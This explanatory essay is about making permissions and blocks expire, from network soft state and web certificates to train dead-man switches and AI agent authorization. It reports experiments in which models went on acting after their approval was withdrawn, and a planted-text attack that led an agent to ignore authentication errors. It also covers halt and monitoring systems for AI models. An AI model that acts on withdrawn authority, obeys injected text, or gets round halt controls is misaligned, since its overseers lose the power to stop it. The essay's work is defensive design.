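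Ji and colleagues found that adding an explicit removal message made soft state much more consistent for little extra traffic. When they also made setup, update and removal messages reliable, soft state was about as consistent as hard state, and sometimes more so. Similarly, an analyst could lift the 2 a.m. block on a supplier as soon as the alarm turned out to be false, and the expiry would cover the case where nobody looks.

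In the model, if the timeout is shorter than the refresh interval, the receiver keeps deleting connections that are still in use. Feldmann puts the best value at about twice the interval. At a 2 percent loss rate, two refreshes in a row go missing only once in 2,500 times. Longer timeouts leave more outdated state behind in every soft-state design except the one with reliable removal. People miss reminders far more often than networks lose messages, so a block that an analyst is supposed to review every day should probably last at least two days.

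### When conditions are worse than expected

Hard state still did well in this comparison. In *On the Robustness of Soft State Protocols*, Lui, Misra and Rubenstein agree that it can always beat soft state if the designer knows the network conditions in advance, but they object that designers usually don't. When losses or attacks exceed what the designer planned for, hard state's performance deteriorates much faster than soft state's.

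In one model, a server had enough capacity for its normal visitors, but attackers reserved some of it and left without releasing it. The hard-state version had a timeout as an emergency measure, but it was 100 times longer than the soft-state one. When attackers made up a tenth of the traffic, the hard-state server turned away close to 30 percent of requests. The soft-state server turned away a far smaller share, even when attackers made up 30 percent of the traffic.

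Lui and colleagues also calculate how often to refresh. Let $L$ be the average lifetime of a connection and $p$ the share of messages that the network loses. Each refresh costs $c_m$, setting up a lost connection again costs $c_s$, and leftover state costs $c_o$ per second. Finally, $q$ is the probability that state is left over when a connection ends. It equals 1 in pure soft state, and $p$ if the sender also sends a removal message, since only a lost message then leaves anything behind. Without the extra weights that the researchers use to represent a designer's priorities, the best refresh interval is

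$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{L\,(c_m + p\,c_s)}{q\,c_o}}$$

Connections that last four times as long need refreshing only half as often. The formula also shows why explicit removal is so worthwhile. At a 2 percent loss rate, explicit removal reduces $q$ from 1 to 0.02, which makes the best refresh interval about seven times longer.

Pure hard state is rare in practice. Matta (2012), in *Management of Protocol State*, notes that hard-state systems usually also need regular signals to detect crashed senders and clean up after them. Adding those signals removes much of hard state's advantage of sending less traffic. Matta recommends soft state with explicit removal, or with the shortest timeout that still works.

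### A block that has to be renewed

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, thousands of computers flood a website or network with traffic. The victim often can't filter the flood alone because its connection is full, so it asks a larger provider to filter the traffic upstream. DDoS Open Threat Signaling (DOTS) is an internet standard that lets software make this request. The current version, RFC 9132 (2021), gives each request a lifetime. The filtering can also stop legitimate visitors.

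Every request must include a lifetime, which sets how long the filtering should last. The standard recommends 3,600 seconds, long enough that refreshing is not a burden and short enough that the filtering ends soon if the victim's software has "unexpectedly quit." A lifetime of zero is invalid. The victim can request an indefinite lifetime by entering −1, but the provider may refuse and grant a limited one. The provider always reports the lifetime it has granted, and its status messages include the time remaining.

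To renew the filtering, the victim's software sends the same request again. The provider must reject a renewal that changes anything except the lifetime, so a renewal can't widen a block from one server to a whole network. If the attack spreads, the software has to make a new request, which replaces the old one where the two overlap. If no renewal arrives, the provider removes the request when its lifetime ends.

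The victim can end the filtering early, but the provider may continue it for a short period, two minutes by default. This prevents the network from switching rapidly between filtered and unfiltered routes when an attack comes in waves. If the victim asks for filtering again during that period, the provider can double its length, up to five minutes.

The victim cannot easily tell when to stop filtering, because a working filter keeps the attack from reaching the victim and so makes it look as if the attack has ended. Under the standard, the victim's software should therefore rely on reports from the provider, which can still see the traffic it is dropping. The manufacturer's analyst has the same problem with the supplier. A quiet internal network does not show that the block is no longer needed, so the analyst has to check what the firewall is rejecting.

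An attack can also cut the connection between the victim and the provider, so that the victim cannot ask for help. To prepare for this, the victim can register a filtering request that takes effect only if contact is lost. The two sides exchange heartbeats, by default every 30 seconds, and treat the connection as lost after 15 go unanswered, which takes seven and a half minutes. The filtering then starts and continues, even if contact returns, until its lifetime ends or the victim withdraws the request.

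None of this requires a person. If the manufacturer's security agent used one-hour blocks and renewed them itself, it could renew the block on the supplier 720 times in a month without anyone reviewing it. The DOTS lifetime protects against software that has stopped running, but not against software that is still running and making mistakes.

### Why web certificates expire sooner

Web certificates gradually moved from long terms to short ones. A certificate is a file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real example.com. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate after confirming that the applicant controls the domain name, and the website uses a secret key to prove that the certificate is its own. A thief who copies the key can impersonate the site.

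The authority can revoke the certificate, but this helps only if browsers find out. ISRG's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, an announcement by the nonprofit behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, calls revocation unreliable and warns that many users stay vulnerable until the certificate expires. The expiry date is part of the certificate, so the browser can check it without contacting anyone else.

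The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, has therefore kept shortening the maximum certificate term. *Ballot 193* (2017) cut it from 39 months to 825 days, and later rules reduced it to 398 days. In April 2025, members voted on a schedule that ends at 47 days, and 25 of the 30 certificate authorities that took part voted for it (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC-081v3*). The table combines the schedule, taken from Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, with two calculations. The third column shows how long a stolen key remains useful on average if it is stolen at a random moment in the certificate's life and revocation fails.

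| Certificate issued | Maximum term | Average exposure after a theft | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 1 |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 2 |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 4 |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 24 days | 8 |
| Let's Encrypt's short-lived option | 160 hours | 3 days | 55 |

The renewal figures are minimums, since careful owners renew before the last day. Certificate authorities also leave a margin. DigiCert, one of the large ones, has limited its certificates to 199 days since February 2026 and will lower the limit to 99 days on March 1, 2027, two weeks before the deadline. Let's Encrypt is moving faster than the schedule requires. Early adopters can already choose 45-day certificates, and other users will follow over two years (*Upcoming Let’s Encrypt Profile Changes On May 13*, 2026).

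Short terms depend on software that renews certificates automatically, since few people would want to do it by hand 55 times a year. Under the old rules, the authority issuing a certificate could confirm once that the applicant controlled the domain name and rely on that result for 398 days. The schedule adopted by the CA/Browser Forum (2025) eventually cuts this period to 10 days. Each roughly monthly renewal of a 47-day certificate will then require a new check, which someone who has sold the name will fail.

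The check does not detect a stolen key. If the owner creates a new key at each renewal, the stolen key becomes useless when its certificate expires, even if nobody noticed the theft. But if the owner's software keeps using the same key, the thief can use it for another term.

Certificates also suit short terms because, unlike blocks, they fail closed. When one expires by mistake, visitors see a warning and the site loses business, but nobody can impersonate it. Even for certificates, the shortest terms remain optional. Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that Let's Encrypt has "no plan to make them the default at this time," though the organisation says owners with fully automated renewal should be able to switch. With a six-day certificate, an owner whose renewal software breaks on a Friday may have only a few days to notice and repair it.

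## What has to happen for an expiry to take effect?

A web certificate's end date works because browsers check it and reject the certificate once the date has passed. Many end dates have no system that enforces them. If the security agent that blocked a supplier at 2 a.m. writes "temporary, remove Wednesday" in the comment field of its firewall rule, the firewall does not act on the comment, and the supplier is still cut off on Thursday.

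For the block to end, a program has to check the expiry date against a reliable clock and remove the rule. Any further blocks the agent has queued against the supplier also have to be cancelled, and any authority it has passed to other agents has to end. Somebody may also have to repair the block's effects, such as a month of missing stock updates.

### Clocks

Suppose a server gives agent A the sole right to edit a price list from noon until 1 p.m. and relies on A to stop on time. At 1 p.m. the server gives the right to agent B. But A's clock is five minutes slow:

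```
            12:00                     1:00   1:05
Server        |------ A may edit ------|--- B may edit --->
Agent A       |------ A may edit -------------|
```

For five minutes both agents can change the list, and A is using an expired right. A server clock that runs five minutes fast also causes a five-minute overlap, from 12:55 to 1:00, which is why leases include a safety margin.

A's clock stops mattering if the server checks the time itself before accepting each edit. The server's clock then has to agree with the clock of whoever set the end date, which may be a separate approval service. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit for this arrangement. If an approval has a term of $\tau$ and each clock is within $\varepsilon$ of the true time, the last possible use comes at

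$$t_{\text{last}} = t_{\text{issued}} + \tau + 2\varepsilon$$

In the worst case, the approval service's clock is fast, so it sets the end time too late, and the checking server's clock is slow. If each clock is off by five minutes, a 24-hour block lasts up to ten minutes too long, which hardly matters, but a 30-second permission could last 21 times as long as intended. Santos-Grueiro estimated a difference of less than a thousandth of a second between two cloud machines with synchronized clocks, so clock error is a minor problem on well-run servers.

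A clock that the agent can set is more worrying. A coding agent with full control of a computer can change its date, perhaps for an innocent reason such as testing a calendar program. In the single-machine tests, Santos-Grueiro used a clock that only counts forward and is not affected by a change of date. But an agent with full control could also stop the program that does the checking, so the clock and the check are safer on a machine the agent cannot administer.

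### A check at the moment of the effect

AI agents often read an approval, prepare an action and carry it out later. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which the agent did something its user's approval did not cover. All of the flaws have since been fixed.

In five of the 17, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. OpenClaw, for example, would run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. It would also carry out an action that was already queued when the owner tightened the rules. In the other twelve, nothing had changed since the approval, but the approval had never covered what the product did. One product ran a command with arguments it had not shown the user, and another loaded a plugin from a different version of the code than the one approved.

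Expiry dates would have done little about these faults. In the twelve cases, the product could exceed the approval immediately, so even a one-minute term would have been too long. In the other five, a short term would only have reduced the time in which the facts could change. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such faults are.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, *commit-time authorization*, requires the service that carries out an action to check five conditions as it does so.

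| Condition | What must be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An approval for this exact action is in force | The owner has withdrawn it |
| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Someone has edited the approved script |
| Completed dependencies | Every step that had to come first is finished | A required review is still open |
| Exact binding | The request matches what the owner approved | The approval is for ticket 42 and the request changes ticket 99 |
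| Eligible path | The task making the request may still proceed | The user has canceled that part of the work |

A single approval has to satisfy every condition that applies. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, and a colleague then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The manager approves the change again for version 8 but withdraws this second approval an hour later. A service that checks each condition separately finds that the first approval is still in force and that the second matches the current version, so it makes the change even though no approval in force covers version 8.

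The check and the action also have to happen as one indivisible step. In one experiment, a program looked up the approval just before changing a ticket. It caught approvals that the owner had withdrawn before the lookup, but missed those withdrawn between the lookup and the change.

This is harder when one service holds the approvals and another holds the tickets. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the approval service issues a reservation that is valid for one exact change, works once and soon expires. If the owner then withdraws the approval, the reservation still works until it expires, so its term should be short.

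But the term can be too short. When 16 workers shared one client program on a desktop computer, almost no changes finished within a term of 100 milliseconds, while nearly 99 percent finished within one second. The program typically took about a third of a second to use a reservation it had received. A faster client allowed a much shorter term. On cloud machines, where each worker had its own process, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and roughly 96 percent of changes finished within 100 milliseconds.

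### Can the agent do the checking?

An agent that understands the rules could in principle notice that its approval has ended and stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed the model to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The model either received no signal, received a notice with the result of its previous step, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

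The table gives the number of runs in which the model completed the task without authority, on services that did not check for themselves.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
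| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks refused some of the requests.

The results in the first column partly reflect the design of the test, since the models could not see some of the changes. But their ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authority in 8 of those 14 cases and Gemma in 13. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none. In most of its failures in the notice column, Qwen failed because it sent the final change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

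The sample is small, with one run per combination of task and condition, but the effect of a notice is too large to be due to chance. Whoever ends a permission should therefore tell the agent, and not rely on it to check whether the permission still holds. A notice still doesn't replace the service's own check, because an owner can withdraw an approval after the agent has read its last message.

Ordinary performance tests can miss the problem. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and withdrew it just before the first change to the database. Four of the five models still completed every task and received full marks, because the official scoring compares only the final database with the expected one.

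An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In an experiment with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, all five models sent two changes to the same ticket in one message, and the owner approved both for version 7. The first change produced version 8, so the second approval no longer applied. LangChain still made the second change in all five cases, while a setup with commit-time checks refused it. The drawback of this strict rule was that it also refused changes after someone had edited a part of the ticket that the agent had never read.

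A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In the coding experiment where a service refused to publish releases after the owner had withdrawn approval, three models had instructions to use a separately approved test environment instead. They did so in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the remaining run.

### Work already in progress

A check at one service does not stop a message already on its way to another. Zhu and Wang describe a canceled task whose queued message could still turn a reservation into a real effect. They use *quiescence* to mean the state in which a retired permission can no longer cause any new effect. In that state, other work may continue under other permissions, and past effects remain.

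Zhu and Wang's protocol reaches quiescence in three stages. In the first, which they call the cut, a central record retires the permission so that nobody can issue new authority under it. Next, each service that could carry out an effect sets up a fence, after which it refuses anything that depends on the retired permission. Finally, the system confirms that every task, message and reservation that began earlier has finished, stopped or moved to another valid permission.

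The last stage has to account for messages in transit. One service may correctly report that it has nothing left to send just after sending a message, and the next may correctly report an empty inbox just before that message arrives, even though work remains. The protocol therefore matches each message with a record that the receiver accepted it, that a fence rejected it, or that it expired.

An end date that only the issuer enforces is comparable to the cut in Zhu and Wang's tests. The cut alone was no better than canceling the task at stopping an effect that was already scheduled. Only a fence stopped it, and the fence also held after a restart and against a process still using an outdated copy of the records. The tests ran on local software, with harmless records in place of payments or messages, so they support the logic of the protocol but not any claim about commercial services.

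The protocol can return "quiescent", "not quiescent" or "indeterminate". If a service does not respond, the answer is "indeterminate", however long the protocol waits. If a company's agent has used an outside service with no way to check or block pending work, the company may never get confirmation that an expired permission has stopped having effects.

### Authority passed on to other agents

Ending a permission is harder still when an agent has shared it with other agents. The system could shut down every agent further along the chain, but some of them may also be working for somebody else. Zhu and Wang let a shared agent continue a piece of work if a second, independent permission covers that work. The system has to switch the work to the second permission explicitly, or the agent might keep using the retired one.

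In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) consider agents that copy, replace and restore themselves. If an agent with a spending limit of 100 units creates two successors and each inherits the full limit, the two can spend 200 between them. Zhu and Wang's protocol instead divides what is left of the original limit among the successors.

An agent may also be offline when somebody revokes the permission it inherited, and later present a saved copy. If the permission contains an end date, as web certificates do, a service that checks the date can reject the copy after that date even if it never heard about the revocation. Until then, the service has to know about the revocation to reject the copy. The end date works however many times agents have passed the permission on, provided that none of them can extend it.

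If an operator restores last month's version of an agent from a backup, its old permissions and unspent budget may come back with it. Zhu and Wang treat the restored agent as a new one that needs new authorization, even if its code is identical. A seven-day term that begins when the agent starts will also begin again after each restoration, while a term that ends on a calendar date will not.

### What the action leaves behind

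How much an expiry can prevent depends on how far the action has progressed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a review of the field, distinguishes several stages. Before an agent has read a file, ending its access prevents it from seeing the contents. Once the agent has saved a copy, the company needs separate rules about what it may do with that copy. After the agent has submitted a request to an outside service, only that service can stop the request. No one can recall information once it has reached a recipient.

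If an agent is allowed to buy one item and its order times out without an answer, the review recommends recording the item as possibly bought until the seller confirms whether the order went through. Otherwise, a renewal that resets the limit to one item could easily lead the agent to buy a second one.

Ordinary software prevents duplicate orders by attaching the same identifier to every attempt, so the seller can recognize a repeat. This is less reliable with AI agents, because after a timeout an agent may split the order or switch to another tool, and the identifier no longer matches.

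Undoing an effect is itself an action that requires permission. Zhu and Wang treat such repairs as separate work with its own authorization. But the agent whose permission has just expired may be the only program with a full list of what it changed. One solution is to give that agent, or preferably a separate cleanup program, a second, longer-lasting permission to remove only the items on that list.

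In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, an object can carry markers called finalizers. Kubernetes does not delete the object until the responsible programs have finished their cleanup and removed the markers. This prevents leftovers, but if one of those programs no longer exists, the object stays until a person intervenes. An expiry that has to wait for cleanup can get stuck in the same way.

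### Halt orders

Expiry stops an action at a time somebody chose in advance, whereas a halt order stops it when a person or program decides it should stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a system for halting AI models on the company's research computers. The system covers jobs such as training, testing and data processing, and it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

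According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training. If they detect a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room. A job must request computing time whenever it needs more output from its model. At the next request, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue and denies the request if it may not. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to shorten, comes from a cache in this authorization step.

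Even the halt order depends on something like an expiry, because a saved permission can remain usable for a short time after the order. The order also applies only to requests for the model's output. A program that the model has already started on another machine may not need the model again, so something else has to stop it.

Control Room fails closed. If it breaks down, or if somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. An agent therefore can't escape a halt by disabling the system that issues it. However, an outage stops every covered job, even harmless ones. That is probably acceptable for research, but less so for an agent that is halfway through moving a company's customer records.

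Halt orders and expiry cover different failures. A halt order can come within a minute of the first sign of trouble, but only if someone or something notices it. Expiry requires no detection but may come much too late. A company could use both, letting each block expire after a day and issuing a halt order if an agent suddenly starts blocking every supplier.

### Mines that must stop working

Any expiry for a landmine has to be built into the device, because no server can refuse the mine's next action. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), an agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires a built-in expiry for anti-personnel mines that armies deliver by artillery, missile or aircraft. These mines scatter over areas that the army may never enter.

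The protocol defines three ways to disable a mine automatically. A self-destruction mechanism destroys it. A self-neutralization mechanism makes it inoperable but leaves it in place. Self-deactivation does the same through "the irreversible exhaustion of a component, for example, a battery". Remotely delivered anti-personnel mines must self-destruct and, as a backup, self-deactivate. The backup can work without a timer or a detonator, because if the mine needs electricity to explode, a dead battery disarms it even when the self-destruction mechanism has failed.

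The protocol's technical annex expresses these requirements as failure rates. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. If self-destruction fails in the full 10 percent, the backup has to disable 99 percent of those mines.

Software vendors rarely describe expiry this way. "Blocks expire after 24 hours" states the intended behavior but not how often it fails. A comparable standard for a security agent might allow at most one block in a thousand to remain in force after 48 hours, and require a second, independent mechanism to reach that figure. The company could then test it by counting the blocks in the firewall that are more than 48 hours old.

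The annex's figures apply to the design of the mines, and conditions in the field may be worse. A deactivated mine also still contains explosives. The protocol therefore keeps the duty to clear mined areas after the fighting ends, and *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), assigns that duty to the government that controls the territory. If a self-deactivating mine has a device that sets it off when someone tampers with it, the protocol also forbids that device from working after the mine has deactivated.

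Under *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996*, anti-personnel mines that soldiers place by hand may stay active indefinitely only if they are supervised. Unsupervised mines must meet the protocol's standards for self-destruction and self-deactivation. For mines that don't meet those standards, the army must mark the perimeter of the area, put up a fence or similar barrier, and have military personnel monitor it. The army must clear the mines before it leaves, unless another state's forces take over these duties. For certain mines that fire fragments in one direction, it can omit the marking and fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays close by and keeps civilians out.

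Talks on autonomous weapons under the same convention have also considered time limits, but less precise ones. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limiting how long, over what area and at what scale such weapons may operate. The 2023 report of the governments' expert group included similar limits among the measures states should take when necessary. Neither document set a number of hours or an acceptable failure rate. A single number would be harder to choose than it was for mines, because a mine stays where it lands, while an armed drone can travel far in an hour and encounter people nobody considered at launch.

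## How do dead-man switches treat human silence?

A *dead-man switch* acts when an expected human signal stops, whereas a self-deactivating mine stops working on a schedule fixed in advance. On a train, the driver keeps a pedal pressed or answers a warning every minute or so, and the brakes come on if the driver fails to. The switch in effect gives the driver a lease to keep the train moving that lasts for seconds. Each press renews the lease, and the lapse state is a stationary train.

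How fast such a switch reacts depends on the interval between expected signals, or heartbeats ($h$), the number of missed heartbeats it tolerates ($m$), and the time it needs to act ($a$). If it acts when one more heartbeat than it tolerates fails to arrive, the longest delay between a person's collapse and the stop is

$$D_{\max} = (m + 1)\,h + a$$

A dead-man switch that requires a heartbeat every 10 seconds and tolerates three misses in a row acts 40 seconds after the last heartbeat it receives. If a person collapses, the switch acts 30 to 40 seconds later, depending on how soon the next heartbeat was due. Tolerating misses makes false alarms rarer. If a network loses one heartbeat in ten at random, the chance that any given four in a row are all lost is 1 in 10,000. Tolerating a fourth miss makes a false alarm ten times rarer but delays the response to every real emergency by ten seconds.

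### Pedals and warning lights

Railways use two kinds of switch. ARTC's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005), written for tracks in New South Wales, defines them by the input they need. A deadman device needs a continuous input, such as a foot on a pedal, and reacts as soon as that input stops. A vigilance device needs a separate action, such as pressing a button, within a set time.

On a freight train with a lone driver, the standard calls for a warning light after 40 seconds without any input, a horn at 50 seconds, and the emergency brake at 60. If the driver presses the button at 80 km/h and has a heart attack one second later, the train travels for another 59 seconds, or 1.3 kilometers, before it starts to brake. If the driver presses only when the light comes on, and the attack comes at a random moment between presses, the average delay before braking is 40 seconds. With a second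 person in the cab, the full cycle is 90 seconds instead of 60.

European Union rules (2025) combine the two kinds. A train must brake if the driver takes no recognized action for a set time. The railway chooses a time between 5 and 60 seconds and must justify its choice. Holding one control for up to 60 seconds without any other action also counts as inactivity. The driver gets a warning before the train brakes. Few systems that wait for a human have a rule this explicit for treating an unchanging signal with as much suspicion as a missing one. An accident in Australia shows why such a rule is needed.

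### The Waterfall accident

On January 31, 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned soon after leaving Waterfall station, killing the driver and six passengers. Railway Gazette reports the train had entered a 50 km/h curve at 117 km/h. The official inquiry concluded that the driver had suffered a cardiac arrest. According to Research Data Australia's summary of the findings, the weight of the driver's legs then kept the deadman pedal in its set position.

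The designers had tried to prevent this by requiring the driver to hold the pedal in a middle position. Pressing too hard or too lightly cut the power and applied the emergency brake. But the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found that an instructor had reported the flaw in 1988, writing that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring." The manufacturer could not reproduce it at first. In 1991 it wrote that the problem was theoretically possible, but only for a driver weighing more than 115 kilograms; the driver at Waterfall weighed about 118 kilograms.

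Investigators tested whether an unconscious driver's legs could hold down the pedal, using police volunteers of the driver's height and weight who pretended to be unconscious. The volunteers held it in place without trying to, and in one posture they needed only one foot. One reason may be that, on the trains tested, setting the pedal took a force of 84 to 96 newtons, but it released only when the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. A limp leg could therefore hold a pedal that it could not have set.

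Some drivers had also deliberately defeated the pedal by wedging a flag between it and the desk. Investigators found marks consistent with this practice in all 29 cars they sampled, although maintenance staff may have made some of them. The pedal in the wrecked train passed its tests after the accident. The routine tests checked whether pressing the pedal worked but never whether an unconscious person would release it.

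The railway had a second safeguard, a guard at the other end of the train who could apply the emergency brake but did not. The NSW Ministry of Transport found that guards were not trained to recognize a speeding train and that junior guards were reluctant to challenge drivers.

The Waterfall train had no vigilance device. About 68 seconds passed between the driver's last probable action and the train passing a signal near the end of its journey. A study for the inquiry concluded that the device fitted to some of the railway's other trains would have slowed this one in time. But the 2005 standard lists a 90-second cycle for intercity trains whose device does not adjust to speed, which would probably have been too slow here. The investigators also warned that a train can reach a dangerous speed in less than the shortest vigilance cycle, so they did not regard the device as a complete substitute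 for the pedal.

### Answering without paying attention

Vigilance devices have their own weakness, which researchers noticed decades ago, in that drivers can operate them out of habit. Peter and colleagues describe the German version, the Sifa, in which the driver holds down a control and has to release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. Otherwise a lamp lights, a horn sounds two and a half seconds later, and the train stops at 35 seconds. Releasing the control for more than five seconds also stops the train. A driver who habitually lets go every 25 seconds never sees the lamp.

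Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, compared how people operated a vigilance device with recordings of their brain activity and eye movements. Early results from the study, which was still in progress, indicated that engine drivers develop a spontaneous rhythm that lets them operate the device correctly even when their alertness is low. In 1997 the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, was still calling for an alerter "that cannot be reset by reflex action."

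One remedy, which ARTC notes some systems use, is to accept a press only after the warning light has come on, so a driver can't stay ahead of the light by pressing in rhythm. Another is to count ordinary driving, such as moving the brake lever, as proof of activity. This spares busy drivers an extra task but still warns a driver who does nothing for a minute.

But a machine can perform some of those tasks too. In 2014, two freight trains collided in Arkansas at 2:28 a.m., killing two crew members on one of them. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that both were probably asleep. It also found that an automatic horn sequencer, which sounds the horn in a set pattern, had kept the alertness device from sounding its warning. The device counted the horn as crew activity, as Transport Topics' *NTSB Rules Crew Was Likely Asleep During Fatal Arkansas Freight Train Crash* explains.

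A driver can also lapse briefly between prompts without triggering the device. Before a tram overturned in Croydon, London, in 2016, its driver may have been in a microsleep for up to 49 seconds, according to STV News' *Croydon tram crash driver may have had 'microsleep'*. A device with a 60-second limit would not have braked during a lapse of that length. New Zealand's accident investigator, TAIC, recommended that the operator Tranz Rail revise its vigilance device to protect better against short microsleeps, and the company agreed. However, shorter intervals mean more prompts competing for the driver's attention. Australia's ATSB doubted that vigilance controls would work as well on busy city lines, partly because of the drivers' workload.

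A heartbeat therefore shows at most that a person is present, not that they are using judgment. At Waterfall it showed only that there was weight on the pedal, and in Arkansas only that a horn was working. Even if an alert driver responds promptly, that doesn't show they have read the next signal correctly. A person can likewise renew an AI agent's permission without reading the request.

### Orders that cancel themselves

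Trading programs on financial markets place orders that stay open for anyone to accept. If a program loses its connection, its prices soon go out of date, and other traders can profit from them. Many exchanges therefore offer *cancel-on-disconnect*, which withdraws a trader's open orders when the connection drops.

The rule usually has exceptions. At CME, the large Chicago futures exchange, the service cancels day orders but leaves orders that the trader marked "good till canceled" or gave a later end date. This respects the trader's earlier instruction, since someone who places a month-long order presumably does not expect to stay connected for a month.

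A program can freeze while its connection stays open, and a disconnection rule would miss this. Some cryptocurrency exchanges offer a countdown command for that case. The command cancels all the program's orders after a set time, say 60 seconds, unless the program sends it again, which restarts the countdown. Kraken's documentation recommends a 60-second countdown and a new command every 15 to 30 seconds. Binance's example for its futures market is a 120-second countdown with a new command every 30 seconds. On both exchanges, sending a value of zero turns the countdown off.

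With Binance's figures, if a program freezes just after resetting the countdown, its orders can still be filled for another two minutes. Kraken advises traders to switch off the countdown before scheduled maintenance. Otherwise the exchange cancels their orders when it comes back online, because it can't tell whether the resets stopped because of its own downtime or a failure on the trader's side.

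Canceling every order can be unsafe. A trader who owns a falling asset may rely on a stop-loss order, which sells the asset when it reaches a set price. Canceling all orders can remove this protection while the trader still owns the asset. Canceling an open order to buy reduces the trader's exposure because it withdraws an offer to take on a new commitment, but an order to sell something the trader already holds may be limiting the risk from an earlier commitment. A switch that treats both kinds of order alike has the wrong lapse state for one of them.

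A countdown command shows only that the part of the program that sends it is running. If that part does nothing else, it will keep restarting the countdown even when the part that chooses prices is stuck. It is safer to send the command only after the program has checked its prices and orders.

### When a drone loses its link

A train can usually stop where it is, but a drone in flight has no equivalent option. A small multirotor falls if it switches off its motors, and a fixed-wing drone can't hover while it waits for its operator. Drones therefore follow a *lost-link procedure*, a set of actions chosen before the flight in case the drone loses contact with its operator.

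ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, lets operators choose what a drone does when it loses contact with them. It can fly back to its launch point, land where it is, or continue a planned mission. Any of these can be the wrong choice. Returning in a straight line may take the drone into a hill or other aircraft, landing may put it on a road, and continuing is dangerous if the mission itself was the problem. The right choice can also change during flight. A drone that has lost its satellite position can't navigate home, so ArduPilot normally lands it instead.

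The procedure also has to work when nobody can correct it. In August 2010 a Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, lost its link to its operators during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning as programmed, and it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control.

Other people also have to know what the aircraft will do. Air traffic controllers can clear a path for a drone that is out of contact if they know its planned route. A drone that improvises a clever solution may be harder to avoid than one that follows a mediocre plan. The same reasoning supports telling suppliers in advance what will happen to open orders if the software agent handling them goes silent.

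### Heartbeats for AI agents

If an operator shuts down an AI agent that directs others, the workers it started may keep running until their own tokens expire, which can take an hour. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a dead-man switch for this case.

Every ten seconds, the directing agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, containing the number of the current ten-second period, and sends it to all its workers. A worker has to attach a recent heartbeat to each request. The service receiving the request checks the signature with a key it has already stored and the heartbeat's age with its own clock. It accepts heartbeats up to three periods old. When the directing agent stops, the workers soon have no fresh heartbeat to attach, so nobody has to find them or notify the services.

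The formula at the start of the section gives a limit of 40 seconds, and Deochake adds any difference between the clocks. A test measured 39.2 seconds. In a stress test with a limit of 8 seconds, an agent two levels below the one that stopped lost access after 8.16 seconds, so a real system should probably allow a small margin. Clock errors matter more, since workers kept their access for 70 seconds when the service's clock ran 30 seconds slow.

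Deochake also tried the design on five workers running GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. After the directing agent stopped, workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 tool calls during the 45-second test and could have continued for most of an hour. Workers that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and none afterward, though 48 calls are still enough to delete many files. In another test, an attacker planted text instructing a worker to ignore authentication errors. The worker obeyed, but the services refused all ten of its attempts.

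The drawback is that a network fault also stops healthy agents. If heartbeats don't arrive for 40 seconds, the whole group freezes, which Deochake calls unacceptable for mission-critical work. In a simulation where the network lost one heartbeat in ten, services wrongly refused 0.15 percent of requests. Random losses alone would cause 0.01 percent, and the rest probably comes from the start of the simulation, when a worker that missed its first heartbeat had no older one to use. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced the rate to 0.01 percent.

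The directing agent can also sign heartbeats for future periods and give them to workers in advance. This reduces false alarms but weakens the switch, because a heartbeat signed an hour ago does not show that the sender still exists. After a shutdown, workers could keep operating until their supply ran out. Deochake recommends keeping the supply to a small multiple of the normal limit.

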